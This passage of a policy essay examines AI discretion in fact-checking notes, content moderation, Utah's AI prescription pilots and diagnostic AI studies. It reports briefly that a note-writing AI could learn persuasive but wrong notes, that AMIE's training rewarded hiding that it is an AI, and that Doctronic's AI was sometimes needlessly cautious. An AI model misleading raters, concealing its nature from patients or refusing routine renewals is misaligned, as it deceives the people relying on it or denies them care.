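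The number of helpful notes per day, from people and AI together, rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Miller and colleagues describe the AI notes as an addition to human work, and 42% of posts with a helpful note had no human note. But their figures also suggest that people are writing less. If humans wrote 100 helpful notes a day before AI arrived, the total would now be 186. If the Community Writer still wrote 52% of them, everyone else, including other AI systems, would be writing about 89. This estimate is rough because the share comes from June and the growth from September. It does fit another of Li and colleagues' worries, that people would lose interest in writing once AI dominated the scheme.

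People still cover things that AI misses. Of posts with a helpful note, 30% had no AI note, and human notes often do well on fast-moving news. In February 2026, X also launched Collaborative Notes. Grok writes a draft and the community improves it, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. Volunteers rate the draft and can suggest revisions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

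All these results measure whether volunteers liked the notes. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of the notes it examined on Covid-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but it appeared before there were any AI writers. One of the models behind the Community Writer was specially trained on what people found helpful in the past, and other parts of the system filter out notes that people are unlikely to approve. Li and colleagues warned that such a system could learn to write notes that are persuasive and seemingly neutral but wrong. Volunteers might not notice, especially if the AI also gathered convincing sources.

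One proposal is to have one AI attack a note and another defend it, so that raters can judge the argument without researching the subject from scratch. A simpler precaution would be to have independent fact-checkers examine a random sample of the AI notes shown to the public. Until someone does this, the evidence that AI writers can win approval across political divides will be much stronger than the evidence that they are accurate.

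### AI that removes posts

An AI moderator that wrongly removes a post harms its author before any person reviews the decision, whereas an AI writer that proposes a bad note usually just wastes a few minutes of volunteers' time.

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms whose staff have reviewed posts by hand. Contractors have employed tens of thousands of these moderators around the world, according to The Tech Portal's *Meta to use AI for content moderation, reducing reliance on third-party vendors* (2026).

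By the summer, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people at Meta, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on Financial Times reporting. Meta plans to raise this above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, also puts AI's current share of reviews at half. His headline presents the target as a share of staff, which is a different claim because the cases left to people may be the ones that take longest.

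There are good reasons to want AI moderators. A scam can do damage within minutes, and software can act on it immediately, at any hour. A single model can also apply a rule more uniformly than thousands of contractors in different countries. Human moderators currently have to look at beheadings and child abuse. Meta lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the tasks it wants to hand over to AI, and sparing people that work would be a substantial benefit even if the software were no more accurate than they are.

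Meta claims that AI moderation is more accurate than human review. It says that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught, and they can work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages. More recent tests, reported by The Decoder, suggest that language models make 13% fewer errors than people when enforcing the rules and find 10% more violations. These are Meta's claims about its own product. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, critics inside the company say that the rollout is too fast and that the models have blocked or hidden harmless posts.

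Even if the 13% figure is right, it is an average, so errors could still rise for some users. In a hypothetical case, human reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong for every group. The AI gets 8.5% wrong for most users, but 20% wrong for speakers of a minority dialect who write 2% of the posts. The overall error rate falls to about 8.7%, a 13% reduction, while the rate for dialect speakers doubles. The risk is realistic. The Tech Portal mentions that automated tools may misjudge context in less common languages, satire and political commentary. A platform could address this worry by publishing error rates for each language and dialect, which is more informative than the number of languages a system can handle.

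A platform also has to choose whether it would rather remove some legitimate posts or miss some abuse. TechRound reports that after Meta loosened some rules, bullying rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of what people viewed on Facebook in early 2025, and violent and graphic material rose to about 0.09%. Meta attributed part of the second increase to adjusting its filters to remove fewer posts by mistake. Better models can reduce both kinds of error, but someone still has to decide how many wrongful removals are acceptable to prevent one more piece of abuse, and accuracy tests can't settle that because it is a judgement about free speech.

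### Complaints and the limit of discretion

A user whose post disappears needs at least to learn what rule he broke and have someone reconsider the decision if he is to accept the moderator as fair. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms by law to do both. Under Article 20, online platforms, apart from most small ones, must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Users can complain about a removed or hidden post or the loss of an account, and someone who reported a post can complain if the platform leaves it up.

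Article 20(6) requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise the decisions on these complaints, and forbids platforms from making those decisions solely by automated means. An AI system may still remove a post with nobody watching, and it may sort the complaint that follows or recommend an answer, but it may not decide the complaint alone. On the entrustment scale, the law allows level 4 for removal, with later review on request.

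That seems roughly the right limit on discretion. Requiring a person to approve every removal would give up most of the speed and send the disturbing material back to human reviewers. If the same model ruled on complaints, the user would get little more than a second run of the process that failed him. Meta says people will keep a key role in its most critical decisions, such as appeals against losing an account and reports to the police. The European rule goes further and also protects someone who has lost one post.

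The rule's weak point is the word "supervision", because a reviewer with ten seconds per case and an AI recommendation on the screen might technically comply while hardly ever rejecting the recommendation. Haupt warned that doctors who oversee software are useful only if they are qualified to do so. The same applies to moderation, where a reviewer needs to know the language and political context of the post as well as the platform's rules, and needs enough time and the authority to overrule the system.

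Complaints are an imperfect check on accuracy, too. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 users complain about their removals, and reviewers restore 50 posts. Half of the complaints succeeded, but the error rate across all removals could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, because nobody has checked the other 900. Users may not complain because the removal was correct, or because they didn't understand the notice or expected to lose. To estimate the error rate, the platform would need people to review a random sample of the unchallenged removals. In its March announcement, Meta promises better ways to appeal but doesn't state how many appeals succeed.

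Meta has a practical reason to keep good human reviewers on appeals. According to heise, its moderation models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions in appeal cases. If reviewers start to approve whatever the model recommends, the next model will learn to repeat its predecessor's mistakes, because humans will have approved them.

Platforms also have to decide appeals in time. A week's delay in restoring an advertisement costs a shop some sales, but the same delay makes an announcement of a protest that night useless. A person should review urgent political posts that pose no immediate danger before the software removes them. If the problem is a false claim, the platform can leave the post up and let volunteers decide whether it needs a note.

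## AI that renews and writes prescriptions in Utah

The law normally lets only licensed people authorise prescriptions, partly because months on the wrong medicine can't be undone in the way that a platform can restore a wrongly removed post. In January 2026 Utah announced a test of an AI system that decides whether to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The system comes from Doctronic, a health company based in New York. In October the state went further and approved a system from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne.

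Seven months into Utah's partnership with Doctronic, a doctor still reviewed every AI prescription renewal before it took effect, as the pilot's first phase required, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Nearly everything known about the system therefore comes from work that a doctor checked first. The Utah Department of Commerce called the system autonomous in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), which describes the pilot's goal better than its practice.

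### The sandbox agreement

Utah is running the test in a regulatory sandbox, which suspends some rules for a company for a limited time and under agreed conditions. The state legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to manage the sandbox. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it cannot exempt a company by itself and has to work with the agency that regulates the field, which for prescriptions is the Division of Professional Licensing.

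The office, the division and Doctronic signed their contract in October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published the signed contract under the title *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The contract lasts 12 months, and Doctronic may ask for one extension of up to 12 more. The division promises not to treat the AI as an unlicensed practitioner when it renews a prescription. It also promises not to discipline a doctor just because renewals went out under her name, as long as she relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient.

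Licensing and professional discipline are two of the protections that let patients use a doctor they have never met, and Utah has suspended both for these renewals. Injured patients can still sue for malpractice, since the agreement doesn't limit what they may claim from Doctronic. Every month, Doctronic has to report to the state how many requests its AI approved and refused, how often doctors agreed, and any complaint or injury it knows about. The office can end the pilot at any time and for any reason. Doctronic may not sell users' data or use it for advertising, which is a small part of what a doctor's duty of loyalty requires.

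In its application, Doctronic pointed out that all but five of Utah's counties had a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. It also argued that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, or after asking a standard set of questions that software could ask. Delays in renewal matter because patients who run out of pills may stop treatment. One estimate links failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

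Faster renewals could prevent only some of these. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, according to Fierce Healthcare. That 30% seems to include people who can't afford the medicine, and faster renewals do little for them.

### How a renewal works

Suppose a woman in a small town takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. It is Friday night, she has four pills left, and her prescription has no refills. Under the procedure in the agreement:

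1. She opens a free account and proves her identity through an outside verification company.
2. She photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and the dose, and checks that the name on the label is hers.
3. The system looks her up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.
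4. The AI interviews her. It asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, changes in her health and any blood tests she was due to have.
5. The AI applies clinical guidelines to her answers. If a renewal looks appropriate, it authorises a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days, and the pharmacy receives a prescription marked as coming from an AI. If her case is complicated or falls outside the guidelines, it goes to a doctor.

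In the pilot's first phase, a doctor also has to approve the renewal before the pharmacy gets it. The woman can ask for a human at any point, and the pharmacist can refer the renewal to a Doctronic doctor if something looks wrong. At launch the company charged $4 per renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The AI could originally renew 192 drugs. The list left out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory tests. The AI also can't start a treatment or change a dose. This would be a narrow scope of practice for a human professional. The list was still fairly mixed for a first trial, ranging from vitamins and hay fever tablets to blood thinners and even flecainide, which controls an irregular heartbeat.

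The woman's own doctor may not know she got her pills. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that patients are responsible for telling their doctors, although the company sends its refill data to Surescripts, where a doctor's software can find it. This could matter if her doctor had withheld the refill to get her to come in for an overdue kidney test.

### How the review is supposed to shrink

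The agreement reduces human review in three phases. In phase one, a doctor reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, doctors review every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. In phase three, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. On the entrustment scale for trainee doctors, this would move the AI from level 3 in phase one to level 4 in phases two and three.

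The figure of 250 counts patients, across the whole list of drugs. The signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients, as does *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford. Becker's Hospital Review, relaying a report by Politico, instead said in January that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication.

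The agreement sorts the drugs into nine classes, so under the version in the press, doctors would have reviewed 2,250 prescriptions in advance. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, there is little more than one patient per drug. Some patients will renew several drugs, but most requests will probably be for common ones, so a rarely used drug could reach phase two before a doctor has checked any renewals of it. Hospitals avoid this problem with trainees by entrusting them with one task at a time.

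Once Doctronic has treated 250 patients, the state requires it to show consistent safety before moving on. The agreement requires the company to measure how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark.

It is also unclear how many cases will be reviewed in phase two. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample only 10%, but the agreement requires doctors to review all of them. The 10% figure may be a misunderstanding, or the plan may have changed, since the office can approve amendments in writing. A cut to 10% would be a mistake. In phase two, the AI's decisions would take effect without a doctor's approval for the first time, so that is when the state would learn most from a complete review.

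Later review works better for renewals than for many other medical decisions. If a doctor reads the case the next morning and finds that the woman should have stopped taking lisinopril, she still has most of her 90-day supply left. A review at the end of the month would protect her much less.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, for example because the patient needed new laboratory tests. The doctors who reviewed its recommendations agreed with 91% of them. They thought it was right to refer 69% of the cases it didn't approve and overly cautious in the rest.

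For 100 typical requests, the figures work out like this:

| AI's decision | Reviewer agreed | Reviewer disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| Pass to a doctor | 19.3 | 8.7 | 28 |
| Total | 84.8 | 15.2 | 100 |

The AI's overall agreement rate, the share of its decisions that a human reviewer would also have made, was therefore about 85%. Without prior review, about 6 or 7 patients in 100 would have received a renewal that the reviewing doctor wasn't ready to approve. In these cases the doctor wanted more information, such as a test result, but hadn't necessarily concluded that the drug was wrong.

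Out of every 100 requests, the reviewers agreed with 65.5 of the AI's renewals and thought it had been too cautious about another 8.7, so they would apparently have renewed about 74. A program that approved every request would have matched them about 74% of the time. Doctronic's AI did better, at 85%, but it agreed with doctors mostly because most people who ask for a renewal should get one.

Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher figure of 97%, which is the share of the AI's recommended renewals that at least one doctor thought appropriate. A second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had withheld approval, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer test would also send some of the approved renewals to a second doctor, who might object to a few.

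If the AI is too lenient, a patient may go on taking a drug that is harming her, whereas if it is too cautious, a doctor spends a few minutes on the case and she waits a little longer. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could tune the system to approve more requests. The state's office wrote in its data sheet that it would like less overcaution eventually, but "we aren't rushing to see that happen". That seems right, because a looser threshold would probably also let through more of the renewals that doctors question.

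### What agreement with doctors leaves out

The reviewing doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the woman on lisinopril became pregnant, for example, she should stop taking the drug because it can seriously harm a fetus. But if the AI doesn't ask about pregnancy and its notes don't mention it, both the AI and a doctor who reads those notes may wrongly approve the renewal. To find errors like this, a doctor would have to interview some of the patients again or look at their full medical records.

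The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, which profits if the AI succeeds. They may have been honest, and they disagreed with the AI fairly often, but the state was right to start an independent review of the data. The sample was small, and people who choose to renew a prescription through an AI may be healthier or better at describing their symptoms than other patients.

Most importantly, agreement between the AI and doctors doesn't show what happens to patients afterwards, which is what patients care about. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on a public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it knew of no serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in each disagreement between the AI and a doctor, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate". An outside security test found that people might be able to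 misuse the system deliberately, although the office thought harm to ordinary users was unlikely.

These are encouraging signs, but a patient whose kidneys are slowly getting worse may not report an incident or connect the problem with a renewal. The absence of serious harm is also as much evidence about the doctors as about the AI, because the doctors could stop a bad renewal.

The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefits, since it planned to measure most of them in later phases. It had heard that patients liked getting an answer at any hour and in several languages, and that some pharmacists found the system convenient. The main justification for the pilot is that people will take their medicine more reliably, but the office has not yet measured whether they do.

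In an earlier Doctronic study of 500 urgent-care cases, the AI chose the same treatment plan as a clinician in 99.2% of cases, but the top diagnosis matched in only 81%. This is weak evidence about renewals because urgent care usually deals with a new problem, while a renewal depends on what has changed since a doctor last saw the patient.

### The medical board's call for a halt

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on the practice of medicine, asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because someone has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether a new drug interacts with the old one, and whether the medicine still works. Patients who keep refilling without this assessment can stay on outdated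 treatment for years.

The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It argued that the pilot was already operating safely and to the usual standard of care because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. Several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch. The state also objected that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting. It invited the board to examine the data and help evaluate future proposals.

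This is a good reason not to stop phase one, when the safety of each renewal depends mostly on how careful the reviewing doctor is. But it doesn't address what would happen without that doctor, which was the subject of most of the board's letter. The American College of Physicians made a more precise demand, urging the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewal until independently validated evidence showed that it was safe, effective and fair. A state could meet that demand without stopping the pilot, and phase one might supply some of the evidence.

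The two sides also compared the AI with different things. The board compared it with a careful doctor handling a refill. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, compared it with what often happens. A covering doctor works through a queue of requests and gives each one limited attention. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for people whose records they have never seen. Utah's pharmacists may also give an emergency refill of many drugs, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed, without a doctor's authorisation.

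If this is the real alternative, an AI that asks everyone about side effects and allergies could be an improvement. But the office admitted the comparison was imperfect. A pharmacist talks to the customer face to face and may remember her, and an emergency doctor can examine her. Doctronic's pilot is also for long-term illness, where the office conceded that incomplete information is most dangerous because a doctor needs to see how test results have changed.

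### What the state changed

The hardest question in the May memo was whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but it doesn't reliably show kidney test results, blood pressure readings, or a hospital doctor's note that the patient should stop taking one of those drugs.

The office considered a rule that the AI could renew a prescription only if it obtained the record from another provider or the patient agreed to a free video appointment. It rejected this rule because, by one estimate, about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and they may be the people who need the service most. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of these options and record their reasons if they decline.

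One of the office's arguments for the softer rule is weak, because the list of drugs seems to have been less cautious than the argument assumed. The office reasoned that a full record would add only modest safety, since the list already excluded the drugs for which recent test results matter most. Yet in the same memo it asked for laboratory results before the AI could renew certain blood thinners, and for a blood test soon after the first refill of chlorthalidone, a drug for high blood pressure. It also gave kidney tests for people taking metformin, which is on the list, as an example of what a medical record can add.

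The office proposed several other changes:

- Doctronic should remove flecainide, and similar drugs for irregular heartbeat, from the list.
- Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI should ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, interacting painkillers and planned operations. Any "yes" should send the case to a doctor, and the patient should see a doctor at about 90 days.
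- The AI should not renew short courses of steroids at all. Patients who take prednisone long-term should see a doctor at 60 days and every three months after that.

The memo also dealt with liability. Doctronic had obtained malpractice insurance that held its AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. But its terms of service declared that the company could not be liable for malpractice, and limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the limit would nearly always be $200. The office wanted Doctronic to delete the malpractice waiver and to lift the limit for renewals in the pilot. This was one of the most valuable changes, because the state had already suspended licensing and discipline, and the waiver threatened the main protection that was left. (Mello had warned in her commentary that the contract was unclear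 about the company's accountability for injuries.)

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for a discussion with the medical board, lists clearer liability terms, better access to records and outside validation of the data among the state's improvements to the pilot. The state had also removed one drug, which explains why Fierce Healthcare gives the number of eligible drugs as 191. It set up a joint working group with the board and an advisory group of clinicians and researchers, which includes Mello. The state did not have to suspend the pilot to do any of this, but it probably would not have done it all so quickly without the board's letter.

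### Federal law

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. The agreement leaves federal law in force and makes Doctronic responsible for any federal permits it needs. Sara Gerke, Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh, who write about medicine and law, have questioned whether the arrangement is legal.

The AI might not legally count as a prescriber. Federal law generally allows a pharmacy to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law. Utah hasn't licensed the AI but has promised not to enforce its licensing rules against it, and a court might not treat that promise as a license. This hardly matters while a licensed doctor approves every renewal, but it would become pressing as soon as phase two begins.

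The other difficulty is whether the software is a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would regulate. In January the FDA declined to comment and said the issue was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. By July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, suggested that the agency might defer to the states, as it has on medical marijuana, or eventually require the company to comply.

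The FDA's restraint lets the pilot continue, but it is a poor basis for a permanent system. The agency can change its mind under new leadership or after a serious injury, and pharmacists in other states can't tell from its inaction how to handle an AI's prescription. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, has said the state is focusing on its own authority and leaving the FDA to work out its position. That is reasonable for a state official, but it means patients use the system without a federal review of its safety.

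### Nolla and first prescriptions

Nolla's pilot gives an AI a harder job than Doctronic's. When Doctronic's system renews a prescription, a human has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug, and the patient has some experience of taking it. Nolla's system has to decide whether a patient has acne and, if so, what to prescribe. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review.

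Two doctors have to approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. Doctors then review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has issued them, until the pilot reaches 500 patients. After that, they check 10% every month. To advance, Nolla needs a 95% agreement rate and no serious harm to any patient.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing drugs on a list of about 190 | Writing first prescriptions for acne |
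| Prior review | One doctor, first 250 patients | Two doctors, first 100 patients |
| Later review | All decisions for the next 1,000 patients | Weekly, up to 500 patients |
| Spot checks | 5–10% a month | 10% a month |
| Pass mark | No figure in the agreement | 95% agreement and no serious harm |

Nolla's conditions are stricter in some ways. A fixed pass mark makes it harder for a company or an official to decide afterwards that a disappointing result was good enough. A second doctor may catch what the first one misses. Because the pilot covers a single condition, the state learns much more from the reviews about each thing the AI does than it would from 250 patients spread over 192 drugs. But Nolla can drop prior review after far fewer patients, even though its AI has more discretion.

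The state also has to be careful about how it counts agreement. Doctronic's results would fail a 95% test based on the first doctor's opinion (91%) or the overall rate (85%), but would pass if either doctor's approval was enough (97%). The choice matters just as much for Nolla, where two doctors review every case. If each doctor agreed with the AI 95% of the time and their disagreements were unrelated, both would agree with it in about 90% of cases, and at least one would agree in 99.75%. Requiring both doctors to agree makes more sense here, because a prescription in the first stage needs both approvals.

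Acne is a sensible place to start, since it is common and rarely an emergency. But treatments range from mild creams to isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects, so the risk depends heavily on which treatments the AI may prescribe. A subscription could also tempt a company to keep patients on treatment longer than they need. Doctors who only compare the AI's prescription with the patient's answers might not notice this, because each prescription could look reasonable on its own.

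Other companies are following. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, also covers pilots by August AI and Legion, and reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on. Expect Fitness is also in the state's programme. Success in one of these pilots wouldn't show that another was safe, because each company has its own software and task. The state has asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals, and the board's members will need time to read them properly if their review is to be more than a formality.

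## AI systems that diagnose patients

An AI that diagnoses patients starts from a complaint, such as a cough, whereas an AI that renews a prescription starts from a human's diagnosis. A cough could come from a cold, lung cancer, or the lisinopril a patient takes for his blood pressure, so an AI diagnosing it has to choose what to ask, which explanations to consider, and when it knows enough to stop.

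These choices affect one another. If the system doesn't ask about weight loss, cancer may stay low on its list, and the system may stop before asking anything that would move cancer up. A doctor who reads the notes could see what looks like a clear case of bronchitis. So diagnosis gives an AI more discretion than renewal does and makes its mistakes harder to spot.

### How Google trained and tested AMIE

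Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text chat and suggests diagnoses. Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, describe the first version. Google had transcripts of nearly 99,000 real consultations to train it on, but they left out many conditions and were full of slang and interruptions. The developers therefore also had AMIE practise on invented patients:

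1. AMIE takes a condition, reads web pages about its symptoms and treatment, and writes a fictional patient who has it.
2. One copy of AMIE plays the patient and another plays the doctor, while a third decides when the conversation is over.
3. A fourth copy, which knows the correct diagnosis, criticises the doctor's replies, and the doctor tries again.
4. The developers train AMIE on the improved conversations, and the new version repeats the process.

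Each round produced 11,686 simulated conversations about 5,230 conditions. The same model invented the patients, played them and judged the results, which is an obvious weakness. The copy playing the patient also had instructions to answer honestly, whereas real patients forget things or mention important symptoms, such as chest pain, only at the end of a visit. One of the critic's criteria was that the doctor's replies shouldn't reveal that it was an AI, and it would be bad for a system to learn to hide this from patients in a clinic.

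Google tested AMIE using actors as patients, as some medical exams do. The actors worked through 149 scenarios by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care doctors, without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialist doctors who judged the consultations preferred AMIE on 28 of 32 measures, and the actors preferred it on 24 of 26.

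This was an impressive result for 2024, but text chat suited AMIE much better than it suited the doctors, who weren't used to it and couldn't see or hear the patient. Tu and colleagues warn that the study doesn't represent normal practice. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) tested a later version that could handle more than text in 210 consultations, but actors still played every patient.

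### A version that needs a doctor's approval

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a version of AMIE that may question patients but may not give them individual medical advice. A separate program checks each reply and removes any diagnosis or recommendation. g-AMIE begins with broad questions, then asks narrower ones to choose between possible diagnoses. It stops when it is confident enough or reaches a turn limit.

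g-AMIE then writes up the case and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor reads the notes beside the full transcript and can edit them. She either approves the message or arranges to talk to the patient herself, and she remains accountable for the decision. On the entrustment scale, this puts the advice at level 3. The interview is closer to level 4, since nobody supervises the questions while the system is asking them.

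The transcript helps with this because a doctor can see that nobody asked about weight loss, but she still has to notice the omission. In one test case, g-AMIE's notes left out the patient's possible need for hospital care.

The test used 60 scenarios with actors. It compared g-AMIE with early-career doctors and with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all under the same rule against giving advice. More experienced doctors reviewed everyone's work. g-AMIE took better histories, and reviews of its work led to better decisions.

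The rule may have put the clinicians at a disadvantage. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates clinicians, who don't normally work this way. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants outperformed the doctors on many measures, possibly because they were more used to this kind of interview. If the format can reverse the usual ranking of human professionals, it could also explain some of g-AMIE's lead.

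### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on AMIE's use with real patients at a Boston primary care clinic between April and November 2025. The 100 adults in the study chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. It told them what the problem might be, and their doctor received the transcript. By then, the developers had stopped giving AMIE special medical training and instead relied on detailed instructions to Google's general Gemini 2.5 models. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study.

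Another doctor watched every chat live and could stop it, which is level 2 on the entrustment scale. The supervisor never had to stop a chat but spoke to the patient on three occasions, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. The absence of stopped chats is reassuring but not strong evidence of safety. Even if 3% of such chats needed stopping, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in 100 chats.

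Eight weeks later, the researchers used medical records to establish a final diagnosis for each of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. The final diagnosis was first on AMIE's list in 56% of cases, in the top three in 75%, and in the top seven in 90%. Doctors who didn't know whose work they were judging found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's staff in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the treatment plans. The staff's plans were more practical and cost less.

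The clinicians had an advantage over AMIE in the comparison because they could examine patients, look up their records and read AMIE's transcripts. But the way accuracy was measured may overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE was scored against a clinician's judgement, often that of someone who had just read AMIE's suggestions. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower, though still high, in the 46 cases that a test did confirm.

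The clinic had already sent emergencies elsewhere, and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone booked in about their mental health, so the study couldn't show whether AMIE would recognise a patient who should go straight to hospital. Real patients were also less predictable than actors. Two had to leave the study mid-chat because they wanted to discuss something other than what they had booked the appointment for.

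The most worrying result is that AMIE's confidence rose during a conversation, but its more confident diagnoses were no more likely to be right. When it started with the wrong hypotheses, further questions didn't improve them. (Human doctors have much the same problem.) A system that stops asking questions once its confidence is high will therefore sometimes stop too early. Unreliable confidence also makes it hard to let an AI handle easy cases alone and refer the difficult ones, because that depends on what ten Cate called humility in trainees, which is knowing when to get the supervisor.

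### An AI that checks clinicians in Kenya

Better diagnoses are useful only if they improve patients' health. The largest test of whether they do took place at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and no senior doctor to consult.

With Penda's AI Consult, the clinician makes the diagnosis and the software checks it, the reverse of AMIE's arrangement. Whenever the clinician finishes a section of her notes, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads them and returns a green, yellow or red signal. She has to look at a red warning before continuing, but she doesn't have to follow it. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. Njeri credits the tool with helping her catch a heart defect she would otherwise have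 missed.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to doctors who reviewed the notes. But when Penda, which runs the clinics, telephoned the patients, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

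*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later, more independent trial, with funding from the Gates Foundation. The researchers randomly gave the tool to 52 clinical officers and withheld it from 51 others. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was the number of patients who had a "treatment failure" within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a missed diagnosis.

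Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower in the AI group, with an odds ratio of 0.77. This reversal can happen because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. If clinics with a larger share of AI-group patients also had sicker patients, the raw percentages would make the AI look worse than it was.

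The adjusted result was still not statistically significant. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but anything from 13 fewer to one more was plausible. The researchers had planned a trial big enough to detect a halving of the failure rate. The result makes a halving unlikely but can't rule out a modest effect. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

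In the trial, a panel of family doctors was more likely to consider the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used AI. However, the panel judged care from the clinicians' notes, and clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into them. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the notes rather than the care. The same doubt applies to the error rates in the earlier study.

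The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. It considered about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. In 71.6% of cases, the panel thought the clinician's response to the warning wasn't justified. Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, would probably give better advice, but that wouldn't help much if clinicians still didn't follow it.

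### When the patient is the one using the AI

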